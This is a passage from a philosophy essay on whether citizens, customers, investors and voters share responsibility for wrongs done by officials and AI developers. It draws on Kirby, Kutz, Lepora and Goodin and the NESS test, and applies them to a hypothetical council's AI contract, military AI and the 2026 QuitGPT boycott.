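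Hobbes's theory is more useful on representatives whose powers are limited. He wrote that the people they represent own only what they commissioned the representative to do. Someone who sends a servant to sell a horse has to honour the sale, but she does not own the theft if he also steals the buyer's saddle. Hobbes thought a sovereign's powers had no limits. Democracies limit their officials, so his modern successors have to say how far the commission extends.

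### Archard and Thalos

In *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, Archard (2013) asks how far a public that authorises politicians to act in its name shares their dirty hands. As Nick quotes him, the public "owns" what its politicians do within their mandate and is the true author of those acts. Archard also treats politicians as moral agents who answer for their decisions, so both they and the public are responsible. Nick complains that Archard says little about what the mandate allows.

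Miriam Thalos went further in 2018. According to Nick's summary, she holds that a politician who acts in good faith within her mandate is only an instrument, and that all responsibility for her actions passes to the citizens. The politician is left only with a feeling of being dirty. A bailiff who evicts a family on a court's order may feel this way even if he is sure that the decision was the court's.

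Politicians have far more choice than bailiffs, which is a problem for Thalos's view. The bailiff has a written order for a specific address, but nobody who voted for Walzer's politician told him to torture a prisoner. Nick argues that leaders in such cases have to interpret so much for themselves that they cannot use the people they represent as an excuse. Following orders is often no excuse anyway. If a man pays someone to kill his business partner, both are murderers.

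The opposite view is that officials take all the blame. In the volume *Compromise*, Eric Beerbohm describes a "textbook model" of dirty hands in which lawmakers who pass an unjust bill shield their voters from responsibility, even voters who campaigned for the bill. Both views assume that politicians and citizens cannot share responsibility. Archard's view is more plausible because it allows them to share it, but he needs to show that citizens authorised the act.

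### What an election supplies

Kirby looks to the law of agency for a stricter account of authorisation. In law, an agent acts for a principal, who must consent to the relationship, control the agent, and give instructions that limit what the agent may do in her name. If the agent does wrong within those limits, courts can treat the principal as if she had done it herself and make her pay punitive damages, because she wanted the act or at least accepted that the agent might do it.

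Suppose a homeowner tells her estate agent to paint over the damp before buyers visit. She and the agent have both cheated the buyer. If he paints over it without telling her, she has not cheated anyone, though she may have to compensate the buyer.

An election gives voters a little of both consent and control. People who voted for the winner consented in some sense, although people who voted for someone else did not. Voters can remove a government, but they usually have to wait years, and in the meantime they cannot direct its work as a homeowner can direct her estate agent.

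Instructions are the hardest of the three to find. Nick recalls that Britain's Liberal Democrats promised before the 2010 election not to raise university tuition fees, then joined a coalition that nearly tripled them. Voters could not enforce the promise and could only punish the party at the next election, when it fell from 57 seats to 8. Kirby mentions the view that elections let voters change who holds office, based on tentative policy preferences, but do not give binding instructions.

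If this view is right, politicians resemble trustees more than agents. A guardian who manages a child's inheritance acts for her, but if he bribes an official to make it grow, nobody blames the child. Hobbes himself wrote that guardians can represent children, but that children cannot authorize what is done for them. Adult voters, unlike children, choose their trustees, so they can be at fault for choosing someone they know to be dishonest, but that is a different fault from ordering the wrongdoing.

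Referendums come much closer to giving instructions. Suppose a town votes to build a flood wall that everyone knows will push the water into a village downstream. The officials who build it are doing what the majority told them to do, so those who voted for it can hardly say the officials acted on their own account.

### The commission in Guatemala

Kirby could have stopped at these doubts about elections. Instead he grants, for the sake of argument, that the public can be a principal, and he argues that officers' dirty hands would still often fail to reach it:

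1. The public authorises institutions, such as a police force or a health department, and not the individuals who work in them.
2. Each institution decides through its own rules and policies what its officers may do in its name.
3. Those limits can be much narrower than the limits the public sets for the institution.
4. An officer who does wrong outside them has acted without authority, so the institution does not share his culpability and cannot pass it on to the public.

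His example is the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG, from its Spanish initials). The Guatemalan government and the United Nations set it up in 2007 to investigate criminal groups with links to the state. Its work led to more than 120 court cases, and in 2015 it uncovered a customs fraud that brought down the president, Otto Pérez Molina. His successor, Jimmy Morales, campaigned against corruption and promised to extend the commission's life. By 2017, the murder rate had almost halved since 2009, and 70 per cent of Guatemalans had confidence in CICIG.

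CICIG could continue only if the president renewed its mandate every two years. In January 2017, during another investigation, it found evidence that Morales's son and brother had misappropriated about 14,000 dollars. The sum was trivial compared with the murders and multi-million-dollar frauds that the commission normally dealt with, and Morales would clearly do everything he could to stop an investigation. But CICIG had promised the public that it would act independently of politicians, and dropping the case would have broken that promise.

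Iván Velásquez, the Colombian judge who led CICIG, could have dropped the case in two ways. He could have persuaded his senior staff to adopt a secret policy of leaving the president's family alone. CICIG would then have made the decision by its own procedures, and the wrong would have been CICIG's and, if the public was its principal, the public's too. Or he could have left the policy as it was and quietly obstructed the case by asking for more research, causing delays and misleading his colleagues. Kirby argues that Velásquez would then have acted outside his authority, and that the public would have benefited without sharing in the wrong. Kirby calls this laundering, and thinks it might have been the most praiseworthy option.

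In fact Velásquez went ahead with the investigation, which led to the arrest of Morales's son and brother. Morales retaliated by refusing to renew the mandate, which ran out in 2019, and Velásquez had to flee the country.

### Ratification and negligence

Kirby adds two conditions. First, the institution must disown the wrong once it finds out, because a principal who knowingly lets an unauthorised act stand ratifies it, or adopts it as her own. If Velásquez had obstructed the case and his colleagues had found out, they would have had to discipline him, most obviously by dismissing him and condemning what he did, even though he had saved the commission.

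Second, the institution must have taken reasonable care in choosing, training and supervising its officers, though it need not have prevented every wrong. A hospital with 5,000 nurses can expect one of them to steal drugs eventually, but it is not negligent if it locks the cupboards, counts the stock and follows up on anything missing.

### A public that profits and then disowns

This can look too convenient, because Guatemalans would have kept their commission, Velásquez would have lost his job and reputation, and nobody else would have borne any responsibility.

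An institution can sometimes fairly disown a wrong. If a cashier overcharges customers without his employer's knowledge, and she dismisses him and refunds the money as soon as she finds out, she has not cheated anyone. But if she dismissed him and kept the money, customers would rightly doubt that she objected to what he did. Similarly, to disown the obstruction, CICIG would have had to reopen the case against the president's relatives as well as dismiss Velásquez. Kirby asks for measures that express disapproval and help prevent a repetition, but an institution should also give up as much as it can of the gains from the wrong.

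Laundering also fails if it becomes routine. Suppose a police force has a written rule against beating suspects, but its detectives beat them anyway to get confessions. Every few years a video comes out and the chief dismisses the officer in it, but the force keeps getting confessions this way. By Kirby's own principles, this force can't be called clean, because an institution's practices can amount to implicit instructions and because the chief has been negligent.

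The more serious problem is that laundering stops working once people count on it. Suppose Guatemalans read Kirby's paper, agreed that a good commissioner would break the rules in such a case, and planned to dismiss him afterwards. The next commissioner would know what they wanted, and the written policy would be a pretence. Henry II's knights likewise killed Thomas Becket without an order, because they believed the king wanted him dead. Bellamy thinks citizens are already in roughly this position, because they require politicians to seem cleaner than they know politicians can be. So the public can avoid responsibility if an officer's disobedience really surprises it, but not if it hopes the officer will disobey and plans to condemn him afterwards.

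The reply also doesn't cover much official wrongdoing. Governments often commit wrongs as policy, with a minister's signature and a lawyer's opinion. No officer has gone rogue in those cases, so whether the public shares responsibility for the wrong depends again on whether it authorised the government to do such things.

### Secret acts

Official policies can also be secret. According to Nick, Thompson doubts that citizens share responsibility for acts they could not have known about, since they had no chance to approve or reject them. Thompson considers three remedies and finds gaps in each. Citizens can review an act afterwards, but the damage may already be done. They can debate a general kind of act in advance, but the right choice often depends on details that only officials know. Or a committee can oversee officials in private, but a small committee of like-minded people may approve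 acts too easily, and officials may not trust a large and varied one with their secrets. Thompson concludes that where all three remedies fail, politicians have "doubly dirty hands, all their own".

One of Nick's examples shows how late a review can come. In 1972 bombs killed nine people in the Northern Irish village of Claudy. Detectives suspected a priest, but the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, the head of the Catholic Church in Ireland and the chief of police arranged for him to escape prosecution, at a time when arresting him might have led to more violence. The police ombudsman revealed this in 2010, after the priest and the three men who made the arrangement had died.

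Kirby says that Levy, Archard, Bellamy, Thalos and de Wijze all hold that citizens authorise such acts in advance by knowingly giving officials the power to act in secret. Some secrecy is reasonable. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* argues that the reasons for giving people a right to government information also limit that right. A citizen's interest in knowing what the police do, for example, does not entitle her to the name of an informant whom a gang would kill.

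But officials can claim to need secrecy whenever it suits them. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, reports that the British government refused to disclose minutes of the Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq, saying that effective Cabinet government required secrecy. As *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* points out, secrecy obstructs elections, public opinion and deliberation, the usual means by which citizens oversee officials. Citizens then have little control over officials, like any principal who cannot find out what her agent does.

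Another defence of prior authorisation appeals to the nature of political authority, which *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* describes as "content-independent", meaning that people have to obey a law because parliament passed it, whatever it says. This does not show that citizens can authorise a secret decision without knowing what it is, because having to obey a decision does not make a person its author. Someone who loses a lawsuit, for example, has to obey the court's judgment without being its author.

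A better answer comes from the limits of an agent's instructions. A client who tells her lawyer to negotiate in private has authorised hard bargaining that she will never hear about, but not bribery. Likewise, citizens who support a published law that lets the police tap suspects' phones have authorised secret phone taps, but not secret kidnappings, even if they know that the police keep secrets.

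Nick does not excuse citizens for choosing not to know. He borrows two figures from the legal scholar David Luban. The fox plans a wrong and makes sure he won't learn the details, while the ostrich hides her head because she fears having to take a stand. Nick thinks most citizens are ostriches. An ostrich who could have looked is at fault, but her fault is closer to the negligent employer's than to that of the homeowner who ordered the painting. And nobody outside a small circle could have learned about the Claudy arrangement by looking harder.

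Citizens may have to pay for secret wrongs even when they could not have known about them. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland for its part in the detention and torture of two men at a secret CIA prison there, and ordered it to pay each man 100,000 euros. Polish taxpayers bore the cost, as an insurer might, although most had known nothing about the prison while it was running.

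### Customers and AI developers

A subscriber directs what a chatbot does for her, so if she tells it to write emails that trick pensioners into sending her money, she is responsible for the fraud. But she has no such authority over the company. She doesn't tell it which models to train or how to guard them, and it doesn't claim to act for her when it decides. Customers can take their money elsewhere, as people boycotting OpenAI have done, but that doesn't give them authority over the company's decisions.

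A customer who commissions work is in a different position. If a bank pays a developer to build a tool that breaks into computer networks, and approves the plans, the bank has consented to the project, given instructions and kept some control. It would share responsibility for the dangers it knew the tool would create.

### Governments that buy AI

Governments often commission work in this way, and armies are the most serious case because they buy systems that help to kill people. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Lukas Filler argues that commanders who use AI can delegate the execution of an attack but keep full moral responsibility for it. Filler thinks a commander should answer for an AI system as a navy captain answers for a collision, even one that happens while she is asleep in her cabin. Filler warns that AI could become "a kind of moral car wash", because commanders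 who see a confidence score on a screen may feel that the system made the choice.

Filler's car wash resembles Kirby's laundry but works less well, because laundering requires a person who can break the rules and take the blame. Filler describes a system that learned in cities to recognise certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life, so the system could mark farmers as targets while working as its designers intended. The army can switch the system off, but that doesn't settle who was at fault for using it there. A soldier who fires at a target his orders exclude can still be a rogue officer in Kirby's sense, whether or not he uses AI.

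Filler holds developers responsible for design flaws they could have foreseen, operators for how they use a system, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. None of this means that voters authorised a particular strike. If a legislature openly approved the use of AI to choose targets, however, citizens who had voted for that policy would be closer to having authorised the resulting strikes. Even then, the commander would keep some responsibility, although Thalos's theory might suggest that it passes wholly to those citizens.

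Filler adds that refusing AI can also give a commander dirty hands. Someone who chooses a slower and less accurate human process over an available, more precise AI system accepts avoidable deaths in order to feel innocent. Suppose that human planners kill ten civilians in every hundred strikes, and tests suggest that an AI system would kill six. If the tests are a good guide, refusing the system would mean four more deaths per hundred strikes. But Filler has in mind systems that are "less proven" than the human process, and also says that commanders should not use a system they cannot reliably understand. The argument is convincing only where the evidence fits the conditions of use. If the tests took place in cities and the next battle is in farmland, a commander who declines to use the system may simply be careful.

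The council in the city case is also the buyer of the AI defence, and can set terms and cancel the contract. An agent's authority normally covers whatever is reasonably necessary for the task. So if the council knew when it signed that the defence required an attack model, it authorised the attack model too. It would be different if the council had bought a finished product that the developer sells to hundreds of cities, because the developer would then be a seller, like a company that sells police cars to a town, and not the council's agent.

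The contract might require the developer to guard the model in a particular way. If the developer secretly did less than that to save money, it would be acting outside its authority, and the council would not share responsibility for that wrong. But the council would have to inspect the security from time to time, and if it discovered the violation and did nothing, it would have ratified it.

### Permission from a regulator

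Developers also work under laws that let them build dangerous models if they meet certain conditions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. A company that follows such a law might say that the public has accepted what it does through its legislature.

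The public has at most allowed the harm. A driver licensed by the state does not drive in its name, and if she runs over a cyclist, nobody says the state did it. California's SB 53 does not even license developers, who can train a model without the state's approval. It imposes duties on companies that build AI for their own purposes. The legislature does not tell them to build anything, and they don't report to it as an agent reports to a principal.

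Hobbes wrote that a person acts by authority if he has a "commission, or licence" from the person who holds the right, as when an owner lets someone else sell her land for her. A developer under SB 53 doesn't act by the public's authority in this sense, because it is using its own freedom to do business, not a right that belongs to the people of California.

Some permissions do amount to authorisation. For centuries, European governments issued letters of marque, which allowed private captains, known as privateers, to capture enemy merchant ships. Privateers worked for profit, but they also fought the government's war under its commission, and their victims could fairly blame the government. A licensed fisherman has permission too, but he fishes for himself and not on the government's behalf. A developer that only follows safety rules is like the fisherman, and one that a government hires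 to attack an enemy's computers is more like the privateer.

Legislators can still be at fault for allowing too much. If they know that a type of model is easy to steal and dangerous once stolen, and they do nothing, people harmed by a theft can blame them for failing to prevent it. But failing to protect people from the developer does not make the developer's decisions the public's own.

### The council's voters

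The supporter voted for the council, and the council hired the developer. Whether they put people abroad at risk in her name depends, as her consent did, on what the council told voters. If the council had campaigned openly on the contract and its risk, her vote would have been close to an instruction. If it kept the attack model secret, she had authorised it to defend the city, and perhaps to keep technical details from attackers, but not to endanger strangers without telling anyone.

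Suppose instead that the council had a rule against contracts that put people abroad at risk, and that its head of computer security signed one anyway and hid the risk. By Kirby's reasoning, the wrong is hers alone until the council finds out. If the council dismisses her but renews the contract because the system works well, it has ratified what she did.

Voters can ratify the contract as well, though less clearly. If a newspaper reveals the risk and the supporter votes for the same councillors again, she may be approving the contract, or she may just like what they have done for the schools. Her vote would be much stronger evidence of approval if the contract had been the main issue in the election.

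The protester did not authorise the council to run this risk, and accepting that the majority may govern does not make its decisions hers. She can therefore accuse the developer, the council and anyone who told them to go ahead. Hobbes would say that she too authorised the council's decisions, because she lives under a council that the majority chose, and that a subject who accuses his sovereign accuses himself. The outsider has authorised nobody in the city.

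## Whether paying, using or voting makes a person complicit

A woman who rents her garage to a man she knows is building bombs there is helping him, even though she has not authorised him to act for her and may hate what he is doing. The subscriber sends the developer 240 dollars a year, though she has no say in which models it trains. The supporter helped to elect the council and may never have told it to endanger anyone abroad. Whether this makes them complicit depends on how much a person has to do to share in a wrong, and on whether it matters that the developer and the council would have managed without them.

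### Joining in

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the participants do together, regardless of how much difference each of them made. He calls this the Complicity Principle. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains it with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese, but each can say "we had a picnic" because each was shopping for the picnic.

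Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. So many planes took part that the city would have burned just as badly with one fewer crew. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about his book, compares a crew member with someone who was at home in Iowa. Neither affected the number of deaths, but we would think badly of the airman if he said he therefore didn't care what had happened.

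A person can join in without wanting the group to succeed. An airman who opposes the raid but flies to avoid a dishonourable discharge still takes part in it. Kutz treats employees the same way. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Another is Miriam, a pacifist whose research, funded by the US Defense Department, will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't sincerely believe her own excuse.

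Pauer-Studer objects that some people can deceive themselves into believing an excuse like Miriam's. She would ask instead whether the innocent description fits the job's purpose, regardless of what the employee believes. This is an improvement, since it would be odd if being better at self-deception made someone less complicit.

Kutz's principle works much less well for customers. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines a shopper called Carla who buys a dress from a national chain after learning that child slaves made it. The chain's employees share the goal of selling dresses at a profit. Carla only wants a dress and isn't thinking of the other shoppers, so she hasn't joined a group with anyone. Likewise, the subscriber wants help with her emails and has no interest in the developer's plans. Lawson (2013) would extend Kutz's principle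 to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. That might include a well-informed customer, but only if buying counts as participating.

### Knowingly helping

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require less for complicity than Kutz does. They hold that a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrong, and either knows that it contributes or is to blame for not knowing. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose. The woman with the garage meets these conditions, and so does an arms dealer who sells to both sides and doesn't care who wins.

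This sets a low bar, but Lepora and Goodin also think complicity comes in degrees. How much blame a person deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible she was for her own act, how much she contributed and how far she shared the wrongdoer's aims.

Lepora and Goodin measure a contribution partly by its "centrality". They list the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and ask in what proportion of them the contribution would be necessary. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that burglars will get into a house with a key the cleaner copied for them, and a 30 per cent chance that they will use a neighbour's ladder. The cleaner's help is then more central than the neighbour's, even if the burglars end up using the ladder.

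Someone who only approves of a wrong contributes nothing to it, so a table in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists condoning among the things people can do without being complicit.

Kutz and Katz disagree about whether people who join in but achieve nothing are complicit. Katz describes a Nazi who posts propaganda to help his group win recruits, but everybody ignores his posts and the other members despise him. Kutz's principle makes him accountable for what the group does, whereas Katz thinks he has only attempted to be complicit. The subscriber's case is the reverse, because she has given the developer money without wishing to join in what it does.

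### Whether one person's part has to make a difference

According to what Kutz calls the individual difference principle, a person is accountable for a harm only if something she did made a difference to whether it occurred. Most people are tempted to accept this principle, and it works well in ordinary cases. If a cyclist falls off before a driver reaches the corner, for example, the driver didn't cause the fall, however badly he was driving.

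But the principle fails when more people take part in a wrong than are needed to cause it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two killers who shoot the same man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. The man would have died even if either killer had not fired, so by the individual difference principle neither is responsible for his death. Parfit thought this absurd. He concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

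The American legal scholar Richard Wright discussed a similar case in 1985. Seven factories each release one unit of pollution into a river, and five units are enough to poison it. Each owner can point out that the other six would have poisoned it without him. Wright's answer was the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which he developed from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the result.

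Any five of the seven factories together released enough to poison the river, and at least five were needed. Each factory is therefore a cause of the poisoning, because it belongs to groups of five that would not have released enough without it. There are 21 possible groups of five, and each factory belongs to 15 of them.

Katz applies the test to a measure that needs three votes and gets four, from A, B, C and D. Katz says A's vote is a necessary part of the set of all four, which can't be right, because B, C and D could pass the measure without A. But A's vote still meets the test, because it is necessary to the set of A, B and C, and the test requires only one such set.

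Some philosophers think this proves too little. A factory owner could admit that he was one of the causes and still ask why he should have shut down, since the fish would have died anyway. One reply is that he couldn't be sure of that. Two of the other factories might have been closed for repairs that day, and then his unit would have been the one that poisoned the river.

Shoppers can sometimes give the same reply. Suppose a shop orders another 100 dresses each time it sells 100. One purchase in every hundred triggers an order for 100 dresses, so on average each purchase leads to one more dress. The philosopher Mark Budolfson, whom Katz quotes, objects that large supply chains don't respond this precisely. Shops expect sales to go up and down and throw away what they can't sell, so nobody would notice one dress more or less. In one version of Katz's example, the chain would stop selling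 the dresses only if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, and a million do. Carla's purchase then has almost no chance of affecting whether the chain keeps selling them.

Katz accepts this but still thinks Carla is complicit, because her purchase helps to cause the wrong in the NESS sense. Katz also concludes, however, that complicity doesn't usually make buying from companies like this wrong, all things considered. That seems right, because a person who is one of the causes has something to answer for, but it may be very little. An owner who is certain that the other six factories are running has less reason to shut down than one who isn't, though he can't truthfully tell the fishermen that he had no part in the poisoning.

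### Voters and the officials they elect

The NESS test is most useful for elections, where a single vote hardly ever decides the result. Suppose the supporter's party won control of the council by 240,000 votes to 160,000. It needed only 160,001, so it would have won without her vote. But her vote and any 160,000 of the others for her party were exactly enough to win, and without hers they would have produced a tie, so she helped to cause the victory. The protester did not, because her vote belongs to no set of votes that would have put the party in office.

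But helping to elect a council is very different from helping to sign a contract. Hart and Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed choice normally breaks the causal chain between other people's earlier actions and the result. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder to clean the gutters and the neighbour uses it for a burglary, the burglary is the neighbour's doing. The NESS test can't explain this by itself, because the ladder was still a necessary element of what actually happened, as were the neighbour's parents.

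Another person's free choice can't always break the chain of responsibility, because accomplices nearly always help somebody who chooses freely. If the neighbour had said what he wanted the ladder for, the man who lent it would be complicit. Complicity depends on how much the helper knew, or should have known, about what the other person would do. If the council promised the AI defence in its manifesto and described the risk to people abroad, a supporter who voted for it knowingly contributed to the contract. If the councillors chose the defence two years after the vote, by comparing bids that no voter had seen, the decision was theirs. Kirby's view that supporting a sound institution isn't complicity in its officers' wrongs fits this second case well.

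The political theorist Eric Beerbohm takes a stricter view of voters. His *In Our Name* (2012) treats complicity as a hazard of democratic citizenship. Citizens have to obey the state, but they also take part in governing it, so they can share moral responsibility for what their representatives do. He thinks the risk of becoming an accomplice gives people a stronger duty to take part in politics, and he wants lawmakers to consider their constituents' moral principles when they decide on policy.

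Beerbohm has a point that voters know officials will have discretion over choices nobody mentioned in the campaign, so they can't always claim to be surprised. A voter who backs a candidate with a long record of cutting corners on safety has some responsibility when he cuts another corner, even if she couldn't have guessed which. But if the candidate had been careful for 20 years, it would be harsh to treat his supporter as an accomplice to his first reckless decision.

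The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith takes nearly the opposite view in *Not in their name*, arguing that ordinary citizens are not culpable for what their states do, but that people who work in public services can be. She thinks a state consists of the people who run it and carry out its work. Citizens are not members of it in the sense that would make its acts theirs, so they don't need to have opposed a policy to be innocent of it.

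This is a good objection to the idea that everyone shares the blame simply by being a citizen. It is less convincing against the idea that people share the blame by contributing, because a person can help a group she doesn't belong to, as the woman with the garage does. Suppose a businessman gives a million dollars to the campaign of a council that has promised to buy the AI defence and openly plays down the risk. He has done much more to bring about that risk than a librarian employed by the city. Lawford-Smith is probably right about most voters most of the time, but for the simpler reason that they contribute and know very little.

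Nick concludes that citizens share responsibility to the extent that they voluntarily contribute to a particular decision or to the wider democratic process. The second part is too broad. The protester voted, marched and wrote to her councillor to try to stop the contract, and in doing so she took part more than many supporters did. One could argue that her vote helped to give the council its authority, but if she had stayed at home, the council would have won by a larger margin and had one fewer opponent.

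The developer is at fault for running the risk that someone would steal the model, even though a thief who steals it and kills 500 people makes another free and deliberate choice. A security guard who leaves a bank's vault open can't excuse himself by saying that the robbers acted freely, because keeping robbers out was his job. People who knowingly helped the developer run the risk are complicit in running it.

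### Twenty million subscriptions

Suppose the developer has 20 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, a total of $4.8 billion, and that its attack model cost $3 billion. Payments from 12.5 million subscribers would cover that cost. The developer could have lost the other 7.5 million and still paid for the model, so it did not need any single subscriber's payment.

The subscriber is still in the same position as a factory owner on the river. Her subscription and any 12,499,999 others add up to exactly the cost of the model, and without hers that group would have been one subscription short. Her payment is therefore one of the causes of the model's existence under the NESS test.

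This assumes that the developer received the money before it built the model and had no other way to pay for it. AI companies often depend on investors. In *Quit ChatGPT*, which calls for a boycott, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) writes that OpenAI is on track to lose 14 billion dollars this year, so subscriptions don't cover its costs. If investors paid for the city's attack model last year, this year's subscriptions can't have caused its training. They may still pay for the computers that run it, or help attract investors for the next one. So a person who subscribed after the training did not help create the danger, but she may be helping to sustain it.

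The model is expected to cause 0.5 deaths a year. Divided equally among 20 million subscribers, this is one 40-millionth of a death each. Britain's yearly road deaths, divided equally among everyone in the country, come to a thousand times more per person.

The figure is the average risk per subscription. If one subscriber cancelled, the outsider would probably be no safer. Parfit warned against confusing a person's share of an outcome with the difference that person makes. In one of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. One of the four knows that somebody else is ready to take his place, and that he could save ten other people on his own. His equal share of the rescue would be 25 lives, but he should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way.

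The figure also doesn't measure blame, since each subscriber's share of the risk shrinks as more people subscribe, without making any of them less blameworthy. An equal division treats a subscriber who has never heard of the attack model like one who urged the company to spend less on guarding it. Dividing the whole risk among subscribers also leaves no share for the developer, who made the decision.

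### Free users, investors, employees and lobbyists

People who use a chatbot for free also support its developer, though less directly than subscribers do. They may cost the company more than they bring in, but they add to the user numbers it can show investors and advertisers.

Users can also supply data. Someone who lets a company train its models on her conversations helps to improve them, and does so voluntarily if she understood the setting. A novelist whose books a developer copied without asking may have contributed more than any user, but she did not choose to, so she is not complicit on Lepora and Goodin's account. Ordinary conversations are about as easy to replace as a single payment. A firm that sells the developer a rare collection of working cyberattacks makes a much more central contribution to an attack model.

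Investors can contribute on a larger scale. A fund that buys a million dollars' worth of new shares gives the developer the same amount that 4,167 subscribers pay in a year. It also wants the company to make money, so it comes closer than a customer to joining in as Kutz understands it. A person who buys shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company, although demand for the shares makes it easier for the company to raise money later.

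Employees do join in, because they share the company's goals and work towards them. But one engineer may teach the model to break into power stations, while another builds the vault that makes the model harder to steal. Both help the company, but the second also reduces the risk of theft. Lepora and Goodin ask how much a person contributed to the wrong, so the second engineer may bear little blame, unless the company would not have risked building the model without her vault.

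Lobbying can contribute to a danger even if it brings the company no money. Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* reports that Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the AI industry, is using 100 million dollars to prevent US states from regulating AI, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, provided half of it. If a campaign like this blocked a law that would have made developers guard their models better, its donors would have helped to cause the risk, not just helped a company that imposes it. Donors who sincerely believed, with good grounds, that 50 sets of state rules would do more harm than good would be less blameworthy, but they would have contributed just as much.

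### The QuitGPT boycott

In late January 2026, a group of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to stop supporting OpenAI by cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports two complaints. The campaign objected that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife had each donated 12.5 million dollars to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump, and that the US immigration enforcement agency was screening job applicants' CVs with a tool built on an OpenAI model. By mid-February, more than 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website.

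The campaign grew much faster at the end of February. Anthropic refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted access to its models, and within hours OpenAI agreed to deploy its own on the department's classified network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the deal at up to 200 million dollars. QuitGPT said the deal allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's technology for "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance.

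QuitGPT soon claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action. According to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, this included people who had cancelled subscriptions, shared boycott messages on social media or signed up on the website. The campaign later raised the figure to 2.5 million, which according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* covered people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of their boycott. Neither figure measures how many people stopped paying. If all 2.5 million had cancelled 20-dollar monthly subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost 600 million dollars a year, but many may have paid nothing, and some may only have shared a post. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so 2.5 million is less than 0.3 per cent of them.

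Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. The number using it fell by 13 per cent that day and by another 5 per cent on Sunday, but was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free download in Apple's US store.

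A lasting effect is harder to find. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot app users falling to 38.7 per cent in March, while Claude's rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. But ChatGPT's share had fallen for four months in a row, so the decline began before both the campaign and the Pentagon deal, and Apptopia attributes it to competition. TechYes' *Openai chatgpt downloads slow down ipo* reports that in April people were still deleting the app at more than twice the previous year's rate, but that its monthly users were still increasing, though more slowly. None of these figures counts cancelled subscriptions.

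eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Sam Altman admitted OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce its Pentagon deal, and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Nobody outside the company can say how much the boycott influenced this.

Subscribers had very little to do with what QuitGPT was protesting. Brockman made his donation as a private person, and the Pentagon pays OpenAI. At most, subscribers helped support a company that then made its own decision to sign with the Pentagon. But people who were never complicit in what a company did can still have a good reason to boycott it, such as wanting to put pressure on it. The sociologist Dana Fisher told MIT Technology Review that a small wave of cancellations rarely moves a company, but that enough of them can. A subscriber who cancels only her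 own account achieves almost nothing, but she may get a response from the company if she persuades her employer to cancel 5,000 accounts.

Boycotters who wanted to stop contributing to dangerous AI altogether had a harder choice. QuitGPT suggested several small services that it said offered more privacy, but it also suggested Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Someone who moved to Claude in early March was paying the company that announced Mythos five weeks later.

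### De Fine Licht's objection

The Swedish philosopher Karl de Fine Licht doubts that complicity gives anyone a strong reason to give up AI. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025), he asks whether a university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of tools like ChatGPT. Critics say it should, because the companies behind these tools use a lot of energy and have relied on badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya to sort through disturbing material.

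He starts by arguing that one university makes no real difference. Companies build general models for everyone, and they would build them whatever a single university decided. He then considers Kutz's principle and similar views, which say that taking part in a wrong can be bad even if it makes no difference. He gives three main replies:

1. The wrongs are not an essential part of AI. A company could pay its workers properly, and a university could choose tools that are further removed from the exploitation.
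2. A university can respond in ways that suit its purpose. It can teach students to use AI responsibly and press companies to behave better, which may do more good than a ban.
3. The argument would rule out far too much. Computers contain minerals that people mine in terrible conditions, so a university that had to ban AI to avoid complicity would have to ban computers as well, and could hardly function.

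The last reply is the strongest, and it applies to individuals too. Nearly everyone who buys a phone, a shirt or a bar of chocolate helps pay for something harmful. If people always had to stop buying things that made them complicit, they would have to give up much of ordinary life.

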